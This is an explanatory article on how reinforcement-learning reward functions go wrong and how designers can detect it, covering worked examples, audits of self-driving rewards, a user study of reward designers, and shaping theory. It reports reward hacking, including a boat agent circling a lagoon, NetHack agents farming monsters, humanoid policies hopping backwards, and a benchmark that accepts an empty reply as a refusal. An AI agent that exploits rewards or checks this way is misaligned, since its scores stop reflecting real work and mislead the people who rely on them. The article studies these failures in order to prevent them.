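# Specifying and comparing reward functions in reinforcement learning to detect misspecification

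## What a reward function is and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. The agent receives a reward, which is a number, after every action, and the reward function is the rule that determines that number. Researchers have trained agents to beat the best human players at Go and poker, to control the plasma in fusion reactors, and to make language models better at mathematics and programming. In every case, someone first had to write a reward function or gather data from which another program could learn one.

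The agent has no information about the designer's intent beyond the reward function. An error in the reward function therefore leads to wrong behaviour, which a more capable agent carries out more thoroughly. Designers would like to find such errors before they pay for training or deploy the agent.

### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state, such as a position on a board, and the agent picks an action. The transition dynamics give the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A transition is one move from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′, and the reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to every transition. The reward is "Markov" in the sense that it depends only on the current transition.

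A small example world has three places in a row: A, B and G. At each step, the agent stays where it is or moves one place. It receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in G and 0 for every other step.

A policy is a rule that says how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. "Move right, and stay once you are in G" is a policy for this corridor. To compare policies one needs a score for a whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the agent goes through, and that score is the return. It adds up the rewards but counts later ones for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

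return = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

In the corridor, γ is 0.9. An agent that starts in A maximizes its return by walking straight to G and staying there. Its first step ends in B and gives no reward. Every later step ends in G and gives a reward of 1, which is discounted to 0.9 on the second step, 0.81 on the third, 0.729 on the fourth, and so on forever. The best return from A is therefore 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. From B, the rewards start one step sooner, so the best return is 10.

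The value of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. It is an expectation because the dynamics or the policy may be random. Suppose an agent tosses a coin in A, stays on tails, moves to B on heads, and behaves perfectly from B onwards. Its value V in A must satisfy V = 0.5 × 0.9 × V + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10, which gives about 8.18. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected return. Regret is the expected return lost by following a policy instead of an optimal one. Starting from A, it is about 0.82 for the coin-tosser and the full 9 for an agent that never leaves A.

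Now suppose that the designer wants the agent in G but worries that it will never find the way, and so adds a reward of 2 for every step that ends in B. The original reward, with its 1 for G, captures what the designer wants and is called the true reward. The reward that the agent trains on is called the proxy reward. Under the proxy, walking through B to G returns 2 + 9 = 11, while stopping in B forever returns 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. The optimal policy under the proxy therefore stays in B, gets no true reward, and has a regret of 9. This is misspecification, a mismatch between proxy and true reward that changes which behaviour is preferred. A bonus of 0.5 would not have changed the best route, since stopping in B would then return 5 and walking on to G would return 9.5. The break-even point is a bonus of exactly 1, which the designer could not have worked out from the idea of giving a little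 encouragement on the way.

### Why real tasks resist specification

In the corridor example, the designer knows the goal and can check the arithmetic. Neither is true in real tasks, for several reasons that tend to occur together.

A designer may have no way to measure some of what they care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that ranks posts for its users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. All four attributes compete for users' limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of their squared values at 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. An optimiser that counts only revenue and engagement,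 equally weighted, raises both to about 7.1 and lets the other two drop. If those drop to zero, the total is about 14. In the simulation, the true total rose at first and then fell, for every possible pair of proxy attributes. A designer who checked only during the early rise would conclude that the proxy works.

Even when everything relevant can be measured, someone still has to decide how much weight to give each measurement. A lockdown policy has to weigh infections against the strictness of the rules, and an insulin controller has to weigh health risks against the cost of treatment. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested whether a good description in words could take the place of exact weights. They had a language model, Gemini 3, write reward functions for lockdowns, insulin and a fleet of autonomous cars.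 In the most generous condition, the prompt included a detailed description of the true reward, written by another language model that had read its code. This is probably more than any real stakeholder could offer. They measured how closely the written and true rewards agreed when ranking 500 trajectories, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The reward the model wrote for the cars agreed perfectly with the true reward, at 1.00, when the true reward was average speed alone. Adding one trade-off, that the cars also had to keep safe distances, lowered agreement to 0.17. For insulin with health risks as the priority, agreement was 0.21. These are averages over three runs. The insulin figure has a standard error nearly as large as itself, but the gap between the two traffic tasks is far too wide to be noise.

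A reward function can also be wrong about rare situations, and testing does not reveal these errors. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer never thinks of lava, and the training world contains none. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava and a reward without one produce the same behaviour there, so watching the robot in training cannot show which one it has. In a world with lava, the robot drives straight through it. If the reward relies on a terrain classifier that was not trained on lava, the classifier's output for lava is arbitrary, and so is the reward.

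People also have goals they cannot put into words. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that users may be unable to work out by introspection what they want from a system that interacts with people. Even pushing a peg into a hole using only camera images usually requires a reward learned from data. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, includes another example, a suitably polite tone of conversation.

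The same collection has the opposite case, in which the goal is clear but useless as a reward. In the dungeon game NetHack, a player wins by bringing an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon to the surface. A program can easily detect this, but it happens so rarely that an agent rewarded for it alone has nothing to learn from. Researchers commonly use the game's score instead, which also rewards killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

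The reward in the boat-racing game CoastRunners failed in much the same way as the bonus in B. The agent was rewarded for hitting targets along the course, which reappeared after a while. It found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. On a track without a lagoon, the same reward might have been harmless. Dharna and colleagues conclude that the reward and the environment must be examined together. They distinguish such cases, which need a new reward, from those in which the reward is reasonable but the agent exploits a bug in the simulator, which needs to be fixed, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy.

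### What no reward on single transitions can express

For some tasks, no reward function defined on single transitions is correct, however skilled the designer. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that such tasks exist for three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each type, there is an environment and a task for which no reward function puts the returns in the required order.

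Their main example needs only two states and two actions. An agent passes through two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. The designer wants it to press different colours in the two rooms and does not care which colour comes first. The rewards for pressing red and blue are r₁ and b₁ in the first room, and r₂ and b₂ in the second, with the discount already applied. The wanted trajectories return r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂, and the unwanted ones return r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂. Each pair of returns adds up to r₁ + b₁ + r₂ + b₂, so whatever rewards the designer picks, some unwanted trajectory returns at least as much as a wanted one.

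The right button in the second room depends on what the agent did in the first, and a reward for a single move cannot take that into account. Including a record of the first colour in the state solves this problem, but Abel and colleagues note that rewards that depend on the whole history become unmanageable as the history grows.

The example is not an isolated case. They drew tasks at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and under nearly every setting some of the tasks had no matching reward. They give an efficient algorithm that takes a small, fully known environment and a task, and returns a matching reward or reports that none exists. They also show that a task may have a matching reward in each of several environments but no single reward that matches it in all of them. This is a problem for a designer who does not know which environment the agent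 will be used in.

How much this matters depends on how one defines a task. If a task is a single fixed policy without randomness, some reward always makes that policy optimal, as Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They prefer a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies correctly. Training in a complex environment seldom reaches the optimum, so the ranking of suboptimal policies affects which policy one gets. Many tasks cannot be expressed by a reward under this standard. Several objectives can be combined into one reward only as a fixed weighted sum, which rules out "make the worse of the two scores as good as possible" and, apart from degenerate cases, "safety first, then speed". Risk aversion, such as preferring a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, usually cannot be expressed either. Nor can most requirements about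 what the agent could have done, such as "always be able to return to the start".

Bowling and colleagues later showed that, on a particular reading of what it means to prefer one policy to another, a reward can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms for choice under risk and a fifth axiom about time. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates this result. If what the designer wants breaks one of these axioms, there is no true reward of the usual form from which to measure a proxy's distance.

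### A wrong reward or a failure to learn

An agent's misbehavior may not come from its reward function, even though that is the obvious thing to suspect. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool, shows how easy it is to misdiagnose the cause. In it, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid from the top left corner to a goal at the bottom right. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −0.1 for each ordinary step, and −10 for falling into either of two pits, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.95. Students can edit the rewards, and a natural experiment is to make the reward for falling into a pit positive.

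The agent ended up in a pit in all ten runs with a pit reward of +5 and in all ten with a pit reward of +20. Anyone watching would explain both results the same way, but that explanation would be false for the +5 reward.

The grid is small enough to work out the optimal policy exactly. The goal is eight steps away and is worth 6.38 from the start, after discounting and step costs. A pit is four steps away, and falling in is worth 0.857 times the pit reward, minus 0.285 for the steps before it. With a pit reward of +5, falling in is worth about 4.0, so the best policy is still to walk to the goal. The agent failed to learn this policy because the pit is close and ends the episode, so its estimates rarely had a chance to reflect the goal's higher value. With a pit reward of +20, falling in is worth 16.86, and jumping in is the correct response to the reward as written. The two options are worth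 the same at a pit reward of 7.774, so an agent that jumps in has failed to learn the best policy if the pit reward is lower than that, and is responding correctly to a misspecified reward if it is higher.

The two cases need different remedies. More exploration could help the agent at +5 but not the one at +20, which is already optimal. Jueng reports first mistaking the +5 case for a faulty reward. The exact optimum settled the question, but nobody can compute it in most environments of practical interest.

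### Three ways to check a reward, and where each falls short

The most common check is the rollout method, which involves training a policy on the reward and watching what it does. This takes a lot of compute because every candidate reward requires a full training run. Gleave and colleagues explain that the method can also produce both false positives and false negatives. A false negative occurs when the reward is right but training fails, which leads the designer to discard a good reward.

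False positives are more worrying. Suppose an agent can reach three states, A, B and C (unrelated to the corridor), and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The reward also ranks A first, but it ranks C above B. Every rollout ends in A, so the reward looks perfect. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state, even though B is still reachable. The rollouts could only test the top of the ranking. The pit at +5 has the same hidden flaw. The goal still ranks first, but a fall ranks above wandering about, so if a wall blocked the goal, the best policy under this reward would be to jump into the pit.

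If a program has learned the reward from examples, an easier check is to hold back some of the data, such as human judgements about which of two trajectories is better, and test whether the reward agrees with them. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that this shows only that the reward is accurate on data of the same kind. Optimisation leads the agent into different situations, where the reward may no longer match what people want. For example, a test set of ordinary boat races is unlikely to include a boat that circles a lagoon.

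The remaining option is to compare the reward directly with another reward function, without training anything. This can cover transitions that no rollout would visit, but simply subtracting one reward from the other gives misleading results. In the corridor, rewards of 100 and 1 for G are far apart numerically but rank all policies identically. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost the same numerically, but reaching G is optimal under the first and avoiding it is optimal under the second. Potential shaping, a way of adding to a reward, can also change the numbers on many transitions without changing the optimal policies. A useful distance has to ignore these harmless differences and still measure the others. Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC that is meant to do this.

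Even a good distance measure needs a reference reward, and the true reward is usually unavailable outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards from different techniques or data sets and looking for clusters, reasoning that a result reached by several methods is more likely to be correct. This is reasonable to the extent that the methods' errors are independent. If the methods all learned from the same people, and those people never thought of lava, the rewards will agree and still be wrong.

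## Audits of published rewards and studies of the people who write them

The boat in the lagoon and the robot in the lava show that a reward can be wrong, but individual cases don't show how common the problem is. To find out, researchers have checked the rewards in published papers and watched people write new ones. Much of the evidence comes from an audit of rewards for self-driving cars and a study of practitioners who wrote rewards for a small game. The two projects share several authors.

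### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They included all 13 such papers they could find at the top robotics and machine learning venues, and six more from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 for close study and had to write to the designers, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive.

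They then applied eight "sanity checks". Four of these identify errors directly. A reward function fails if it rewards a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless. It also fails if it ranks two drives in the opposite order from the one everyone would choose, if maximizing it would mean taking more risk than people accept, or if it has a loophole that trained agents exploit. The other four look for warning signs: an outcome that matters is missing, an outcome counts twice, the designer tuned the reward by trial and error, or the paper leaves out part of the problem.

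Reward shaping means rewarding behaviour that should help the agent learn, such as with the bonus for B in the corridor. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards contained shaping. Designers rewarded cars for staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking, or steering straight, and penalised them for changing lanes. These incentives encourage reasonable habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of the 13 were among the papers studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or mentioned a guarantee such as the one potential shaping provides. Only one discussed harm from shaping. Its designers noted that their car, in a racing game, took poor lines through the track because the reward kept it in the centre.

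What counts as shaping is partly a matter of judgement. One borderline case rewarded the car for keeping to the right-hand lane, which is legally required in some US states but only a courtesy in others.

Rewards based only on outcomes are also hard to specify. To reward progress towards the destination, Knox and colleagues first tried measuring the fraction of the route covered. Under that measure, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though they would much rather use the second. They also suggest pricing every outcome in money, so that nobody has to invent weights. Some of these prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

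### A crash compared with a parked car

The most telling check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. In the slides for a talk, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox shows how easily a reward can favor the car that crashes. If a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing, its total is 3, while the parked car's is 0.

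Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine ranked the crash above staying parked. One of the seven came from the racing game, where crashing matters less. The table gives the undiscounted returns for five of the nine.

| What the reward was written for | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning left at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
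| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Town driving, paid by distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, paid by speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |

(For the crash in the crowd, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their final result for this reward uses the right value.)

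In the bottom three rows, the reward for moving is so large that the crash penalty barely affects the total. According to Knox and colleagues, the distance-based reward penalizes a crash by 0.00002, less than it gives for moving forward one millimetre.

The intersection and crowd rewards pass this test, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash is acceptable under each one. Suppose the car can either stay parked or set off, arriving safely with probability p and crashing otherwise. The two choices have the same expected return at some value of p, and driving has the higher expected return at any value above it.

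The intersection reward is simple enough to work through. The car loses 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful turn takes four seconds, or 20 steps, so it returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that doesn't move runs into the time limit of 20 seconds, or 100 steps, and returns −1. The break-even point is where

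−1 = p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × (−10.1),

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving once the car completes slightly more than five turns for every crash. Counting the half-turn before the crash, that is about 5.6 turns per collision. A turn is about 20 metres long, so the car may crash every 0.11 kilometres. The designers trained with a discount factor of 0.99, and including it raises the figure only to about 0.14.

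The crowd reward is the strictest of the nine, and its break-even point is one collision every 1.02 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues took crash rates for human drivers from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). US drivers aged 16 and 17, the worst group, had 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 112,000 kilometres. Drivers in their sixties, the best group, had one every 668,000 kilometres. They also wanted a level of risk that society clearly rejects, so they multiplied the teenagers' rate by 37, an estimate of the effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. At that rate, a drunk 16-year-old would crash about every 3,000 kilometres. They write that a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that and still be acceptable under even the strictest reward, though dividing these figures gives a number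 closer to 3,000.

The comparison is rough because a car that only crosses intersections meets more danger per kilometre than an ordinary driver does, and many minor crashes go unreported. But correcting for these differences would have a small effect compared with a factor of thousands. The collision penalty would have to be about ten million, instead of 10, for the intersection reward to require the safety of a sober 16-year-old driver.

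Nobody sets the crash penalty at ten million, for a practical reason. An agent that is still learning to drive crashes constantly, and under a huge penalty it may correctly learn that it should never move, and so never improve. Knox and colleagues accept this but answer that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, the true reward stays fixed, and the leniency during training is explicitly temporary.

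All nine rewards rank arriving safely above crashing, so an agent that can drive safely has an incentive to do so. The error matters when safe driving is impossible, for example in thick fog, and the car ought to stay where it is. Test drives in good conditions would not reveal this error, just as they would not reveal the one in the reward that ranked C above B.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method of validating driving rewards besides these eight checks. It rightly describes some of them as impractical to do by hand, such as checking whether a reward encourages any undesired behaviour. The comparison with a parked car, however, takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

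### How practitioners design rewards

Eight of the teams behind the driving papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it, and adjusted the weights or the terms until they were satisfied with its behavior.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this habit in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They first surveyed 24 practitioners from the research divisions of two large companies and from two US universities, who had all designed a reward in the previous year. Twenty-two (92%) had used trial and error on their most recent reward, and 15 had shaped it. Eighteen had judged their rewards by watching the trained agent (the rollout method). Only two had scored example trajectories, which is roughly what the comparison with a parked car requires.

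Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving, and seven because it had found a loophole. Closing a loophole brings the reward closer to what the designer wants, whereas changing the reward to help a stuck agent improve alters the problem to suit the agent. With 24 volunteers, the percentages are imprecise, but they are consistent with what the driving teams reported.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

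Booth and colleagues needed a task with a known true reward to see how trial and error affects a reward. They adapted Hungry Thirsty, a small game that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. An agent lives for 200 steps on a square grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some moves. At each step it can move in one of four directions, eat or drink.

The agent's aim is to be hungry for as few steps as possible. Eating satisfies hunger for a single step, so the agent has to keep eating. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. Drinking at the water ends thirst, but thirst returns with 10% probability at each step. A good agent walks to the water, drinks, walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty, and returns to the water.

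A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]

The true reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], gives 1 for each step on which the agent is not hungry. It is sparse because an untrained agent rarely eats. A designer might therefore be tempted to add some reward for not being thirsty, as progress toward eating.

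### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward can be overfitted to the learning algorithm and settings on which the designer tuned it, much as a model can be overfitted to its training data. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats another reward with that algorithm and those settings but loses to it across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

They built rewards from nine values between −1 and 1, removed those that obviously failed to describe the task, and kept 5,196. They trained agents on every one with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, ten times per setting. They then ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents had spent fed over the whole of training, and repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates. (The learning rate determines how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates.)

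They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of rewards two rankings put in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. Tau was 0.04 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.5, 0.07 between 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. Between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05, it was 0.11. Ties aside, even a tau of 0.12 means that the rankings agree on only 56% of pairs, so a designer who knows which of two rewards worked better in one setting can predict which will work better in the other only slightly better than chance.

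Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since Booth and colleagues used only ten runs per reward. They don't report how much a ranking changes when the same setting is run twice. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal under a given reward, not just how easily the agent learns it. The 0.11 for the learning rate is easier to interpret because the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

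Another 1,000 runs for each of the largest differences showed that noise cannot explain them. Agents trained on the rewards [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] were in the fed state for about 13,000 of 400,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and for about 94,000 with 0.8.

In an encouraging result from the appendix, the best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. This is the true reward multiplied by 0.55, with 0.05 subtracted at every step. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so the subtraction affects all policies equally. In the longer runs, this reward did about as well as the original winner at 0.5 and clearly better than the original winner at 0.8. With the higher learning rate, however, it did worse than a reward that gave 1 for being fed but thirsty and almost nothing for being fed and not thirsty.

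The choice of algorithm mattered too. Booth and colleagues trained agents with four algorithms on 107 rewards that people wrote in their user study. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms and 0.25 for the sixth. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], agents trained with DDQN were fed on 232,055 of a million steps, and agents trained with A2C on 107 steps. This was the most extreme of many cases, so some of the gap was luck. In 30 new runs, the gap narrowed but was still very large, at about 139,000 steps against 15,000.

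This is also a problem for research on algorithms. If a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then tests another algorithm on the same reward, the other algorithm is at a disadvantage unrelated to its quality.

### Thirty people with an hour each

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to solve Hungry Thirsty. The group included one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, train at least three agents, and submit the best combination, all while thinking aloud. Each participant received $40, and the ten with the best agents were promised another $10. They worked in a notebook that showed the true aim and plotted progress towards it. The first 12 people struggled with a 6×6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4×4 grid.

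All the algorithms participants could choose from were able to learn from the true reward, so nobody needed to shape it, but 97% of participants did. Participants tried about four different rewards on average.

To test the submitted rewards, Booth and colleagues calculated the optimal policy for each one directly from the rules of the game, so a failure to learn couldn't be mistaken for a faulty reward, as it was with the pit at +5. They called a reward valid in a layout if its optimal policy kept the agent fed as often as the optimal policy for the true reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were as far apart as possible. The participants knew that the corners were random, but they had no reason to keep testing a reward that had worked in the layouts they happened to see.

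Booth and colleagues also report that, of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) overfitted their rewards. In the most striking case, a participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which kept DDQN agents fed for 138,092 steps, but then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which kept them fed for 1,031.

The 68% should be treated with some caution because it includes anyone who had tried a reward that beat their final choice by 20,000 steps, or 2% of the total, under at least one of three standard algorithms. It also ignores the algorithm the participant had chosen, which the final reward may have suited better. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had tried a clearly better reward than the one they chose.

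### Why the agent would drink forever

One participant reasoned aloud that being fed and not thirsty was best, that being hungry and thirsty was worst, and that "being not thirsty is better than being not hungry", and chose the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The optimal policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink until time runs out, even though the values for the four conditions look sensible.

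An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, and earns 0.3 at every step. In the hardest layout of the 4×4 grid, walking to the food takes nine steps. The agent has about a 39% chance of not becoming thirsty on the way, and even then it earns 0.3 per step during the walk, the same as if it had kept drinking.

At the food, thirst arrives with a probability of 10% per step, so the agent gets ten meals on average. Nine of them leave it fed and not thirsty, for a reward of 1 each. The tenth coincides with the return of thirst and costs 0.35. The agent then has to walk nine steps back, hungry and thirsty, losing 1 at each. Compared with earning 0.3 at all of these steps, and ignoring discounting, the trip changes its return by

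9 × (1 − 0.3) − (0.35 + 0.3) − 9 × (1 + 0.3) = 6.3 − 0.65 − 11.7 = −6.05.

So even a lucky trip earns less than standing still, and on an unlucky one the agent turns back without eating. With adjacent corners, three steps apart, trips roughly break even. Lowering the 0.3 to 0 would not have fixed the reward, because nine meals would then earn 9 and the walk back would lose 9. Under the true reward, drinking earns nothing and walking has no penalty, so every meal is a gain.

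Booth and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that this way of thinking was the main cause of invalid rewards. Of the 30 participants, 83% at some point ranked the four conditions by how good they were and assigned numbers to match. But the agent adds up rewards over time, so a small reward it can collect at every step may be worth more than a large one it has to travel for. Only 30% of participants mentioned accumulation. One of them explained that an agent rewarded for being hungry but not thirsty "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". Yet this participant's own reward function gave 0.5 for exactly that condition, and Booth and colleagues use it as an example of one that fails when the corners are far apart.

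They recommend writing a true reward that defines the problem and a separate one that helps the agent learn, which the designer may tune like any other setting. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) goes further and gives non-experts a procedure. The procedure starts from the outcomes that matter in a task, selects a set of measurable ones, and sets their weights through repeated questions about the person's preferences, so nobody has to assign a number to a state.

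It is unclear how far the user study generalises. Its participants, mostly students, worked on one small game for an hour, and an engineer with months to work on the task would presumably catch an agent that never leaves the water. But real tasks have far more than four numbers to set, and few come with a plot of the true reward. The study's method requires knowing that reward, so it cannot be repeated on a task like driving. For such cases, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward with a person's preferences instead.

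### Audits since 2025

More recent audits cover benchmarks for AI agents built on language models. These benchmarks use automatic checks to decide whether an agent has completed a task, and such a check is effectively a sparse reward. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks. Seven had checks that did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded, and seven had tasks where agents could succeed without the ability being tested or fail despite having it.

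One of these benchmarks, τ-bench, includes requests that an airline agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The check accepted an empty reply as a refusal, so a program that always returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time. Doing nothing scored too high here, the opposite of the error in the parked-car example. Zhu and colleagues chose the benchmarks for their popularity, so the seven-in-ten figure may not hold for benchmarks in general, but it does show flaws in benchmarks that people rely on.

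*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to do this work. The model's instructions define a fault as a gap between what the task description tells the agent and what the tests require, and suggest imagining five competent developers who receive the description but not the tests. For rewards used in training, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the literature on programming agents, lists misaligned proxies among the common failures and recommends that researchers report how they designed their rewards. Knox and colleagues made nearly the same recommendation five years earlier.

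Trial-and-error reward design is now partly automated. A language model writes a reward as computer code, a program trains agents on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and tests 30 of their design choices, only four of which clearly helped. It also finds faults in the rewards that researchers use to score the results.

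In HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling. Two of the researchers watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural. Two raters from the project's own team are weak evidence, and the strange movements could have come from training, so the team also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained policies, so the fault was in the reward. In another set of tasks, which simulates robots caring for patients, a policy scored well at scratching an itch while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

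## Proofs about which added rewards are harmless

For the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely, the designers mentioned no guarantee that their shaping was harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved such a guarantee in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They showed that designers can add one kind of reward without ever changing which policies are optimal, and that any other addition changes the optimal policies in some environment.

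### A bonus that makes the agent go in circles

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Half of each circle earned a reward and the other half brought no penalty.

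The same thing can happen in the corridor of A, B and G, where γ is 0.9 and each step ending in G earns 1. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move from A to B. (Standing still in B earns nothing this time.) Starting from A, going to G and staying there returns 3 + 9 = 12. Shuttling between A and B earns the bonus on the first step, the third, the fifth and so on, which comes to

3 + 3 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.81² + … = 3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8.

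The optimal policy is now to shuttle forever and never reach G. For a bonus of b, shuttling returns b / 0.19 and going to G returns b + 9. The two returns are equal when b is about 2.11, so a bonus of 3 changes the optimal policy, but a bonus of 2 would have been harmless.

The obvious fix is to penalize the agent for going back. The penalty comes one step after the bonus of 3, when rewards count for only 0.9 as much, so it must be 10/3 to cancel the bonus exactly (3 − 0.9 × 10/3 = 0).

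### Why the potentials cancel

The theorem turns this repair into a general recipe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might express how close the state is to the goal. The added reward for a move from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding F to any reward function leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, for any dynamics and any bounded potentials.

To see why, write out everything that F contributes to the return of a trajectory through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

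[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and the first of these terms shrinks to zero as T grows. So

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence where it starts. Every trajectory from the same starting state loses the same amount, so the best trajectory does not change.

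In the corridor, potentials of 0 for A and 10/3 for both B and G produce the bonus of 3 and the charge of 10/3. They also change the reward for some other moves:

| Move | True reward | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B to A | 0 | −10/3 | −10/3 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| B to G | 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| Stay in G | 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

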